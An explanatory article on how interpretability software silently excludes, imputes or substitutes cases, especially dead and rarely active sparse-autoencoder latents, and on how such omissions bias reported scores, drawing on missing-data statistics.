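# Silent exclusions and fallbacks in interpretability software

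## How interpretability software produces a result, and where cases drop out

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by looking at more than its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on a network's internal mechanisms. Most of this work uses software libraries. A researcher specifies a model, a body of text and a quantity to measure, and the library returns a number, a table or a plot. To produce that result, the library applies many small rules about which cases to count, how to handle missing or undefined values, and how to proceed when the model contains a part for which the code has no instructions. Many of these rules leave no trace in the result.

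### What the software measures

The models are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the outcome back on. Slightly simplified from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, one layer does this:

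x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Contributors to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research journal, describe the blocks as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and these terms are still in use. Real models also rescale the vector before each block. Zhang and colleagues leave this normalisation step out of their equations and explain the omission in a footnote.

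An activation is the number that a unit inside the network produces on a given input. If a neuron in layer 5 outputs 3.1 on the token "Paris" and 0 on the token "the", those are two of its activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label, and researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get round this. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, with the letters changed here, it takes an activation vector x and computes

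h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector h is much longer than x. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x, while a penalty keeps most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h is one latent's activation on a given token. The reconstruction for "Paris" might be 2.1 times a direction for cities plus 0.8 times a direction for France, with thousands of other latents at zero.

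Nobody can label that many latents by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a latent activates and writes a short description. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict where the latent activates, and the score measures how good the predictions are. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) defines several versions of this score. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and marks those on which it expects the latent to be active; if it is right on eight passages out of ten, the score is 0.8. Fuzzing works at the level of single tokens. The judge sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and picks out those where the highlighting is correct. In simulation, an older and more expensive method, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token,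 and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Researchers also measure how a component affects the model's output. In ablation, they switch the component off, usually by setting it to zero, and see what changes. Suppose a model's average prediction error is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when the researcher sets one layer's activations to zero, and is 3.5 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues compute "loss recovered" from three such numbers, here (3.5 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9, which means the reconstruction avoids 90 per cent of the error that zeroing adds.

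An attribution is a number that assigns part of a model's output to one input feature or internal component. For example, if a toy model outputs 3a + 2b, changing the inputs from zero to a = 1 and b = 2 raises the output from 0 to 7, and a sensible attribution gives 3 to a and 4 to b. The attributions should add up to the change in output, and any difference between their sum and that change is the convergence gap. In a transformer, layers and attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so attributions can be calculated for them in the same way.

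### One measurement from start to finish

*Automated Interpretability* is the research organisation EleutherAI's guide to Delphi, its library for describing and scoring latents. The guide opens with a single command that runs a whole measurement on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and an accompanying sparse dictionary.

The program first loads the model. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) contrasts two ways of building interpretability libraries. Some libraries rebuild each architecture in their own code, which gives every model the same interface but can introduce small differences from the original. Others wrap the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose library most researchers use to load models, and so inherit any changes Hugging Face makes. Either way, the loaded model depends on decisions the researcher may never have looked at.

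Then the program runs text through the model. The command sets the number of tokens to ten million but doesn't specify a dataset, so Delphi uses its default. The guide's example of this step splits the text into sequences of 256 tokens. Many libraries also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before each text. TransformerLens, a widely used library, does this by default, "even for non-BOS-trained models", as its developers note on the reference page for the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

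While the model processes the text, Delphi stores the activations, their locations and the tokens. Every later step of the analysis works from the stored file rather than the model, so it cannot use anything that was not stored.

The next step is selection. The option `--max_latents 100` limits the run to the first 100 latents at the chosen place in layer 5. The dictionary holds about 32,000, judging by its name. Coverage is the share of the intended cases that enters the reported figure. Here it is about 0.3 per cent if the intended cases are the whole dictionary, and 100 per cent if they are the first 100 latents. The option `--filter_bos` removes activations on the BOS token. Delphi also divides the remaining passages into one set for writing descriptions and another for testing them.

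The default explainer model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, writes the descriptions, and the detection scorer tests them. If a latent never activated in the ten million tokens, the explainer has no passage to describe, so the code has to leave the latent out, assign it a score or stop.

Finally, the program logs summary figures, including an F1 score (which combines the share of activating passages the judge found with the share of its picks that were right), and draws histograms of accuracy. The researcher sees a distribution and perhaps an average. The run's label is also worth checking, because the example command names the run "llama-3-8B", a different model from the one it measures, presumably a leftover from an earlier version of the guide.

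### Silent exclusion, imputation and fallback

A silent exclusion is a step that removes cases (units, tokens, prompts, latents) from an analysis without recording the removal in the output. "Output" here means the number, file, table or plot that reaches the next reader, not text that appeared only on screen while the program ran. For example, if a researcher asked for 100 latents and Delphi's histogram showed 93, with no count on or beside it, the exclusion of the other seven would be silent.

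Imputation means replacing a missing or undefined value with a chosen number. For example, the simulation score is a correlation, which divides by the spread of both series. If a latent is at zero on every sampled token, its spread is zero, the formula comes to 0/0, and the computer returns NaN ("not a number"). Suppose two other latents score 0.8 and 0.6. Imputing a zero for the NaN gives an average of 0.47, while excluding the NaN gives 0.70. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell which method was used.

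A fallback is a substitute rule, method or code path that software uses when the intended one does not apply. A loader set to use a fast attention routine may run a slower one if the necessary package is missing. An attribution tool may apply a general-purpose rule to a type of layer for which it has no specific rule. Every case stays in the analysis, but the software uses a different method from the one the researcher asked for on at least part of the model.

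Any of these steps can be reasonable. The definitions depend on whether the output shows the step, not on the size of its effect, which depends on which cases are dropped and how they differ from those kept. Two recent papers show the difference in visibility. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, reports that 141 of 150 sampled latents passed a screen for how often they activate. Readers can calculate that coverage is 94 per cent of the sample, and the paper also gives the band of activation frequencies from which the sample came. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a similar filter. The researchers discard a latent if it has no activation above a tiny threshold outside its strongest positions, because the test needs separate examples from those other positions. They prepare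 more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 remain after filtering. The paper states the rule and the reason for it, but the final count is 100 whether the filter removed two candidates or two hundred.

Other choices can also change a result and are easy to confuse with silent ones. A documented default is a setting described in the manual that applies unless the user changes it, such as the BOS token setting in TransformerLens. The user can find it in the manual, but a reader of the user's paper may not know about it, because authors seldom report the settings they left unchanged. A choice that appears only in an appendix is also disclosed, though not next to the number it affects.

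A bug can drop cases without anyone having chosen to exclude them. Dumas describes one involving Hugging Face's transformers library. From version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return their activations as a bare array, where earlier versions wrapped the array in a tuple (a short list of items). Older analysis code commonly takes the first item of whatever a layer returns. That item used to be the activations for every text in a batch, but is now the activations for the first text only. If no later step checks the shape, the program keeps running. Dumas reports that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". Such a bug can have the same effect as a deliberate silent exclusion, but it needs to be fixed, whereas a deliberate choice needs to be disclosed.

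Averages vary less between runs when more latents are randomly sampled, but a fixed rule biases every run in the same direction, and repeating the run does not reduce that bias. A reproducible number is therefore no evidence of full coverage. Karvonen and colleagues require all metrics in their benchmark to be deterministic, which makes comparisons between SAEs fair, but a deterministic program leaves out the same cases each time.

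The table below marks on the pipeline where each kind of step typically enters.

| Stage | Exclusion | Imputation | Fallback or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model | Layers that the loader skips | Starting values for weights missing from the file | Changes to the weights; a slower attention routine |
| Run text | Text beyond the length limit | Padding tokens that fill up short texts | Default dataset; automatic BOS token |
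| Store activations | Special tokens; layers without a recording point | Zeros for values below a storage threshold | A different recording point from the one requested |
| Select units and tokens | Inactive or rare latents; everything after the first N | None as a rule | Reserve candidates in place of discarded ones |
| Score | Latents with too few examples; unreadable answers from the judge | A fixed score for an undefined one | A general rule for an unknown layer |
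| Average and plot | NaN values that the average skips; points outside the axes | NaN values that count as zero | Automatic choice of bins and ranges |

### Three cases

In the main text of *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues explain that a language model writes a description for "each selected latent". They give the selection rule only in an appendix, where a list of settings specifies 1,000 non-dead latents. A dead latent is one that never activates on the text used to check it, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), so the label depends on the text as well as on the latent. The appendix also states that every evaluation masks the beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, because some existing SAEs never trained on them. A reader of the whole paper can find both exclusions, but the caption of the main chart of scores names only the metrics and the SAEs, so someone who sees the chart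 on a slide can't tell that anything was excluded. There is still a good reason for masking the special tokens, even though the chart doesn't disclose it.

A fallback announced only by an on-screen warning is harder to classify. Suppose a model has 24 layers of a type for which an attribution tool has no rule, so the tool applies a general rule and issues a warning. According to the manual page for Python's *warnings* module, Python by default writes the message to the error stream, which is separate from the program's results, and prints only the first occurrence for each place in the code that issues it. The user therefore sees one line for 24 substitutions, perhaps just before several thousand lines of progress messages. A program can also switch warnings off, or turn them into errors that stop the run. The saved attributions contain no sign of the fallback, so a colleague who opens the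 file a month later cannot tell that it happened. Under the definition above, it counts as a silent fallback unless the program also writes the warning into the results or into a log kept with them. Developers may find this harsh, since they did issue the warning, but only the person running the program had a chance to see it, and only for a few seconds.

The third case is a default that changed between versions. TransformerLens used to alter a model's weights on loading: it merged parts of the normalisation steps into neighbouring weights and centred others around zero. This preserves the model's predictions but changes many of the internal numbers that an analyst reads. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loading method that keeps the original weights unless users request the old processing. The TransformerLens developers call this "the biggest behavioral change" in their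 migration guide and print the old and new code side by side. The default was documented both before and after the change. It fits none of the three definitions, because no case drops out, nobody fills in a value, and no substitute replaces a failed method. Scripts that keep the old loading call also keep the old processing. The change could mislead a researcher who replaces only that line, or someone reading two papers whose methods sections mention TransformerLens without further detail. The activations in those papers may be in different coordinates, and the reader would need both the version number and the loading call to tell.

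## How leaving cases out shifts an average

Suppose a researcher wants the mean score of every latent in a dictionary, but the software averages only the latents it kept. Write c for the coverage, m_in for the mean of the kept latents and m_out for the mean that the dropped ones would have had. The mean for the whole dictionary is

m_all = c × m_in + (1 − c) × m_out

The software reports m_in. Subtracting m_all from it leaves the error:

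m_in − m_all = (1 − c) × (m_in − m_out)

Dropping latents shifts the mean score by the share dropped multiplied by the difference between the mean scores of the kept and dropped latents. If the kept latents score 0.2 higher on average, dropping 10 per cent of all latents raises the mean by 0.02, and dropping half raises it by 0.10. If the two groups have the same mean score, there is no error, whatever share is dropped.

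Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer, and they have found that the gap matters at least as much as the coverage. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. When the Pew Research Center compared a survey with a 25 per cent response rate to a more thorough one that reached 50 per cent, 77 of 84 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate, about 61 per cent, but its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19 per cent below the census figure, presumably because ill people answered less often. Low coverage therefore shows only how large the error could be.

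### A filter with scores on both sides

In interpretability work the gap is usually unknown, because nobody scores the dropped latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* is an exception. The researchers showed a judge model five stretches of protein, four on which a latent activates and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A latent passed if the judge was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. They also measured each latent's stability, meaning how closely it matches a latent in dictionaries trained from other random starting points.

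Of the 141 latents tested, 17 cleared the stability threshold, and nine of those passed (53 per cent). Of the 124 below the threshold, eight passed (6.5 per cent). The formula gives an error of (124/141) × (0.529 − 0.065), or about 0.41, which is the difference between 53 per cent and the whole panel's pass rate of 12 per cent. The researchers report all these figures and use the filter to save money, since it cuts the number of evaluations per passing latent from 8.3 to 1.9. But quoting 53 per cent as the share of interpretable latents would overstate that share more than fourfold. The filter also removed eight of the 17 latents that passed, including three that respond to zinc-binding sites, and the researchers caution against using stability as a hard rule for exclusion.

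*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that in language models, too, latents that appeared in more training runs had higher detection scores on average, although many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

The protein researchers tried another filter that comes close to selecting on the outcome itself. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and this filter keeps a latent if at least half of the positions where it activates strongly hold the same amino acid. Of the 25 latents it kept, 14 passed the judge, compared with 3 of the other 116. One likely reason is that the judge relied on much the same property as the filter. A mechanical rule that used only the highlighted amino acids passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge had passed. When the filter and the score measure nearly the same property, the mean score of the kept latents mostly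 reflects the filter. In the extreme case, if a researcher drops every latent that scored below 0.7, the mean of the rest cannot fall below 0.7, however bad the dictionary is. By contrast, dropping every odd-numbered latent from an ordinary dictionary would remove half of the latents but barely change the mean.

### Why the cases are missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. Statisticians have since sorted missing data into three classes, based on what the chance that a value is missing depends on.

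Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. A researcher who scores only 100 latents out of 32,000, and draws them with a random number generator, creates missing data of this kind. The mean of the 100 is noisy but unbiased. Taking the first 100 is nearly equivalent if the dictionary's order is arbitrary, but some training methods, such as Matryoshka SAEs, put broader features first. The term is newer than the idea. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't contain the term, and instead adds a condition that the observed data be "observed at random".

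Data are called "missing at random", confusingly, if the chance that a value is missing depends on things the analyst has recorded but, given those, not on the value itself. Suppose half of a dictionary's latents are frequent and half are rare, and a researcher scores all the frequent ones but, to save money, only a random half of the rare ones. If the frequent latents average 0.7 and the rare ones 0.9, the mean of the scored latents is about 0.77, while the true mean is 0.80. The researcher can correct this bias by counting each scored rare latent twice. A US education survey in 2005 had the same problem because women answered more often than men. Weighting the answers by sex resolved it.

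Weighting works only if some kept cases resemble the dropped ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* discards latents with no activation outside their strongest positions. This rule depends on recorded activations, so it meets Rubin's definition. But it discards every latent with that pattern, so any estimate of their scores has to extrapolate from latents that behave differently.

In the third class, data missing not at random, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, a judge model might give unreadable answers more often when a description is vague, and the code might drop those latents. They would probably have scored low, but the file doesn't show how low. Surveys of volunteering have a similar problem because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. This is true even within demographic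 groups, so the usual weighting doesn't remove the bias.

Trimming a file can change the class of missingness. The stability filter leaves data missing at random as long as the file keeps the stability values of all 141 latents. If a colleague receives only the 17 scores, the data are missing not at random for that colleague, because latents with low scores are more likely to be absent and the file no longer contains the stability values that explain their absence.

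### Bounds, and two dictionaries

The data that remain cannot show whether the missing values are missing at random. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls that assumption "non-refutable" and recommends finding out first what the data imply without it. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the dropped latents can average anything from 0 to 1, so the true mean lies between

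c × m_in and c × m_in + (1 − c)

The width of this interval is 1 − c, the share of cases dropped. When that share is small, the bounds can be informative. In the protein study, 17 latents passed and nine were dropped before scoring, so the pass rate for all 150 lies between 17/150 and 26/150, or roughly 11 to 17 per cent.

In an invented example, two dictionaries are the same size, and the software drops dead latents and averages the scores of the live ones. In dictionary A, 95 per cent of latents are live, with a mean score of 0.80. In dictionary B, 60 per cent are live, with a mean of 0.84.

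| Treatment of the dropped latents | Mean for A | Mean for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.80 | 0.84 | B |
| Counted as 0 | 0.76 | 0.504 | A |
| Counted as 0.5 (chance) | 0.785 | 0.704 | A |
| Counted as 1 | 0.81 | 0.904 | B |

The rows for 0 and 1 give Manski's bounds: 0.76 to 0.81 for A, and 0.504 to 0.904 for B. A's interval lies inside B's, so the data alone do not determine which dictionary has the higher mean. If the dropped latents in both dictionaries would have the same average, B has the higher mean only when that average is above 0.73. A researcher who has a view on whether that is plausible can state it. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

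Leaving cases out can change a ranking even when coverage is high, if the scores are close. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on image models and tested two additions to the training objective. Their main score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. In one setting, the standard method scored 0.519 with 140 dead latents, which never activate (about 98 per cent coverage), and one of the additions scored 0.522 with 254 dead latents (about 97 per cent). The score is undefined for dead latents, and the paper averages a companion measure over active latents only, so these means presumably exclude dead latents too. If so, counting each dead latent as 0 lowers the scores to 0.510 and 0.506, which puts the standard method ahead. The other addition had a higher score and fewer dead latents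 than the standard method in this setting, so it ranks ahead either way. Readers can check this because the table lists the number of dead latents beside each score.

### Which question the average answers

Reporting 0.84 for dictionary B may be legitimate. A user who opens B to see what a model did with a particular prompt will see only latents that are active on it, and wants to know how far to trust their descriptions. The mean over live latents is the right measure of this, and counting dead latents as zeros would distort it. In detection scoring, a zero means that the judge was wrong about every passage, which is much worse than guessing. A dead latent has no description to mislead anyone, so it is odd to score it below a live latent with a useless description.

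Researchers often keep the two matters separate for this reason. *SynthSAEBench* counts dead latents separately and treats them as wasted capacity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists five criteria for a good dictionary, and it separates "no dead units" from the requirement that each latent have a single meaning.

To judge how much of the dictionary is usable, a user needs the 60 per cent as well as the 0.84. A user may also need the number of live latents, not just their share. If B had 100,000 entries and A had 10,000, B would have 60,000 live latents and A would have 9,500. A user who wants many good descriptions and doesn't mind the dead entries might reasonably choose B.

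The defence is weakest when the two means are used to compare training methods. Medical statisticians know this problem from trials in which some patients die before the follow-up. A memory score after death is undefined, and *The survival-incorporated median versus the median in the survivors* (2021) distinguishes this from a score that is missing. Both can occur in one trial, as in *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024), where some patients die and some survivors are too ill to attend. Dead latents may be a similar mixture. Some would never activate on any text, while others would respond to a subject that the test text does not cover, and only the latents in this second group have a score to estimate.

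*Outcomes Truncated by Death in RCTs* (2023), a simulation study, found that comparing only the patients with complete data is a poor choice unless the treatment has virtually no effect on survival. If the frailest patients die under a treatment, the patients left to measure are healthier. Similarly, a training method that leaves 40 per cent of latents dead may have a high mean because its difficult latents never became active.

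One remedy from medicine, which *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) describes as common, is to make death part of the outcome and rank it below every result a survivor can have. If we then use a median instead of a mean, we don't have to decide whether a dead latent scores 0 or 0.5, because only its rank matters. The median for all of A would be the score of a latent near the middle of its live ones, while the median for all of B would be the score of a latent only a sixth of the way up from the bottom of its live ones. This ranking still assumes that a dead latent is worse than a live one with a wrong description, which a user who fears being misled could dispute.

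Another remedy is to compare only patients who would have survived under either treatment. Nobody can identify these patients in a trial, because each patient receives only one treatment. This is easier with dictionaries. Jacquier and colleagues trained theirs in pairs from the same random starting values, so a researcher could compare only the positions that are live in both. The comparison would be fair only if a position comes to represent much the same thing in both dictionaries, and they illustrate this with a single latent.

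All these averages count every latent equally, which Zhang and Wang also question. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation and tested whether a judge could use a latent's description to order three examples by strength. The judge succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but the top latents appear in far more explanations of what a model did. If a researcher weights each latent by its share of activation, a dead latent has a weight of zero, and leaving it out doesn't change the average. The comparison between A and B would then depend on how well the descriptions fit the most active latents in each, and neither 0.80 nor 0.84 measures that.

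## Inactive and rarely active units left out of scores

Scoring programs often skip latents that never activate on the test text, and some also skip latents that activate only a few times. Delphi is a useful example because the online post *automating interpretability with agents* calls it "the current standard" for labelling SAE latents, and Paulo and colleagues, who released it, published counts of how many latents such a rule affects.

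### How Delphi drops a latent

In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, through the model in 256-token windows and stored the activations. The stored file has no record of a latent that never activated.

The code then gathers examples for each latent, which are stretches of 32 tokens that contain at least one activation. It can then exclude latents that have too few examples. In an older version of Delphi's guide, EleutherAI told users to set this minimum. The sample configuration sets it to 200, and with that setting, latents with fewer examples never reach the explainer model.

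For each remaining latent, the explainer writes a description from 40 activating examples. The judge then evaluates 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. In the paper's comparisons, the activating examples come from ten bands of activation strength, ten from each, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. A full run uses 140 activating examples, so a minimum of 200 leaves some margin.

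Finally, the program averages over the latents that have scores. If a researcher asks for 1,000 latents, of which 150 never activated and another 150 had too few examples, the average covers only the remaining 700.

One of Delphi's developers has said that, as far as they knew, the pipeline dropped dead latents silently, and that different levels of dead latents probably affect the score. The developer also pointed to a new pull request, number 100, that proposed logging the exclusion more clearly. Like an on-screen warning, a log entry doesn't help someone who sees only the average score.

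EleutherAI's guide to release 0.1.3 doesn't mention a minimum. Its example code creates the configuration objects with empty brackets, so their defaults apply. The guide lists no count of excluded latents among the summary figures, although the program may log more than the guide lists. The figure of 200 comes from an example in the older guide, so the threshold for a particular run is best checked in the configuration code of the version used.

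There are good reasons to require a minimum number of examples. A description written from five examples may be poor because the explainer saw so little, even if the latent has a clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer more examples raised scores slightly. Scores from few examples are also noisy. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 200 passages and about 9 with 20. This noise matters a lot when deciding whether to trust one description, but much less for an average over hundreds of latents. A researcher who wants the average could score the rare latents on whatever examples exist and report them as a separate group.

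### Dead on which text?

Rare latents, unlike dead ones, do activate, but fewer times than a minimum such as 200. The numbers of dead and rare latents both depend on how much text the program reads.

A minimum of 200 activations in 10 million tokens is one activation per 50,000 tokens. If a researcher keeps that minimum but stores only one million tokens to save time, the cut-off rises to one activation per 5,000 tokens, and the program drops many latents that it would have kept in the longer run. The count of dead latents also depends partly on chance. A latent that activates once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37 per cent chance of never activating in a sample of that size, assuming that activations are independent. In real text they tend to cluster, because a document about falconry mentions falcons many times and most other documents never do, so a sample is more likely to miss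 the latent.

The type of text matters too. Paulo and colleagues counted activations for two SAE dictionaries trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, one with about 131,000 latents per layer and the other with about 16,000. The table's figures are averages over layers, and its column for rare latents includes the dead ones.

| Dictionary | Text | Window | 200 activations or fewer | No activations |
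|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| 131k | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | – |

The Pile is another public text collection, which Paulo and colleagues describe as closer to the SAEs' training data. In the larger dictionary, 15 per cent is nearly 20,000 latents per layer and 1 per cent is about 1,300, so at least 18,000 latents per layer would count as dead on RedPajama but activate on the Pile, even though the SAE is the same. Lengthening the window to 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, had a similar effect. For example, a latent that responds when a text returns to something from 500 tokens earlier cannot activate in a 256-token window.

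With a minimum of 200, coverage of the larger dictionary would be 70 per cent using one of these two collections and 85 per cent using the other. Two papers could therefore report a "mean score of live latents" for the same dictionary but leave out quite different latents.

The choice of text can also affect comparisons between dictionaries. On RedPajama, a minimum of 200 would drop about 30 per cent of the larger dictionary and 10 per cent of the smaller one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to its training data. They also report that SAEs with more latents get higher scores. If the same minimum applied in that comparison, it left out a much larger share of the bigger dictionary. The finding stands if the missing latents are excellent detectors of subjects the sample didn't cover, but if they are hard to describe, some of the advantage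 comes from the filter. The activation counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, but scoring the same latents on the Pile would help, since many of the missing ones activate there.

Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up individual latents and their descriptions, gives details on each latent's page of the text used to find its activations. The page for one latent in Pythia-70M, a small language model, lists 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, or about 4.2 million tokens. In this sample, a latent that activates once per 50,000 tokens would activate about 84 times, while one that needs more than 128 tokens of context would not activate at all. Readers can use these details to judge how little they can conclude when a page shows no activations. Masking special tokens can also make a latent look inactive if it activates only on those tokens.

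### Live samples and a mistaken result in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues average their automated interpretability score over 1,000 non-dead latents sampled from each SAE. That is about a quarter of the latents in their smallest dictionaries, which have roughly 4,000, and 1.5 per cent of those in the largest, which have about 65,000. The sample would be the same size for a dictionary with 6,000 live latents as for one with 60,000. The benchmark also tracks how often every latent activates, as Karvonen and colleagues explain in an article about the project, so a reader can find the share of dead latents under a different metric.

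Dead latents also misled the same researchers on a metric called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But training rewards the SAE for using few latents, and it can use one fewer by building the "starts with S" information into the "short" latent. The first latent then activates on nearly all words that start with S, but not on "short". Anyone who relied on its description would be wrong about exceptions like this, which follow no obvious pattern.

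To measure absorption, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's first letter from the model's activations. They then find the latents that best predict the same letter, and look for tokens where the probe is right but these latents fail. A token counts as a case of absorption if another latent that points in a similar direction to the probe supplies at least 40 per cent of the signal the probe detects.

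In December 2024, they reported that ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU types, which they wrote had "significantly worsened" the problem. They mentioned in the same article, in a passage about future plans, that their ReLU SAEs had many dead latents. They then switched to a better training method for ReLU SAEs and reran the benchmark. In a March 2025 update, they reported that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all, and that they believed the high percentage of dead latents had caused the earlier result.

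This is plausible. Absorption needs a specialised latent, such as the one for "short", to take over from the general one, and a dictionary with few live latents can have fewer specialised ones. The December article also found that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so a large dictionary with mostly dead latents may have behaved like a small one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new training method may have changed more than the number of dead latents. A cleaner test would compare SAEs of each type that have the same number of live latents.

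In this case, the dead latents made a dictionary look better without being filtered out of an average. They had never learned to do anything, including the undesirable behavior that the metric measures. Reporting coverage beside the automated interpretability score would not have corrected the absorption score, but it would have given readers a reason to doubt it.

### Why some models have far more dead latents

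The share of dead latents varies widely between models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models, using the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and range of learning rates. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest positive latents on each token and set the rest to zero. The share ranged from under 5 to over 95 per cent. It was close to zero for GPT-2, an early language model, and 72 per cent for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, it ranged from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones.

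Simon and colleagues trace most of this to the model's average activation. In some layers, a few numbers in the activation vector are large and nearly the same on every token. Suppose one number is always about 1,000 and the rest vary around zero by about 1. Before training, a latent's weights are random. If its weight on the large number is +0.01, the latent receives +10 on every token and is always on. If the weight is −0.01, it receives −10 on every token, and the rest of the vector is too small to switch it on.

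In general, let x be the activation vector for a token, μ its average over all tokens, and w the weights of one latent. Before the SAE sets anything to zero, the latent's value at the start of training is

z = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is a constant shift and the second varies with the text. To measure how far the shift dominates, Simon and colleagues define

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector, and the bars denote a vector's length. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, the middle layer of ESM3 has about 8, and AlphaFold3 has about 15.

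A latent is dead from the start if its shift is so negative that even its largest upward fluctuation in the test sample leaves it below zero. With random weights, the shifts of different latents follow a bell curve whose spread is proportional to ‖μ‖. The fluctuations of a single latent have a spread proportional to ‖σ‖, and in a sample of N tokens the largest is about C standard deviations, where C depends only on N. The latent is therefore dead if its shift is more than C/γ standard deviations below the average shift, which is zero. This gives

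P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26. With γ = 1 the formula gives almost no dead latents, with γ = 8 about 30 per cent, and with very large γ nearly 50 per cent, since about half of all random weights point away from the mean. The amount of text enters here too. With 10 million tokens, C rises to about 5.2, and the figure for γ = 8 falls from 30 to 26 per cent.

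TopK SAEs have a second cause of death, because a latent can be positive and still never be among the k largest. When γ is high, the winners are nearly the same latents on every token. The probability of being dead for either reason is then approximately

P(dead) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

for a dictionary of n latents. With k = 64, n = 8,192 and γ = 8, this comes to about 97 per cent. As γ grows it approaches 99.2 per cent, the point at which only 64 latents ever activate.

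Simon and colleagues checked the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer. The Spearman correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second, where 1 means that the two measures put all cases in the same order. The correlation was 1 in artificial data where they set γ themselves. On some real layers, the first formula predicts slightly too many dead latents because real activations have more extreme values than a bell curve, and an occasional extreme token switches on a latent that the formula counts as dead.

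Training revives some of these latents. Those whose values were too small to make the top k mostly return within about 200,000 training steps, as the values of the selected latents shrink. The revival of those with permanently negative values depends on the SAE's bias, a vector that is subtracted from every input and gradually approaches the mean. In the artificial data, with γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99 per cent of the mean within 200,000 steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50 to 70 per cent after two million steps, and 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead. The share of dead latents in a published SAE can therefore also depend on how long it was trained.

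Researchers commonly try to revive dead latents with AuxK, an extra training objective that trains them to help reconstruct what the live ones miss. It could not bring the share of dead latents in the worst models below 75 per cent. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops live latents from dying while the winning latents shrink, and that it doesn't noticeably speed up the bias. That would explain why it helps at moderate γ but not at high γ, where most dead latents were dead from the start.

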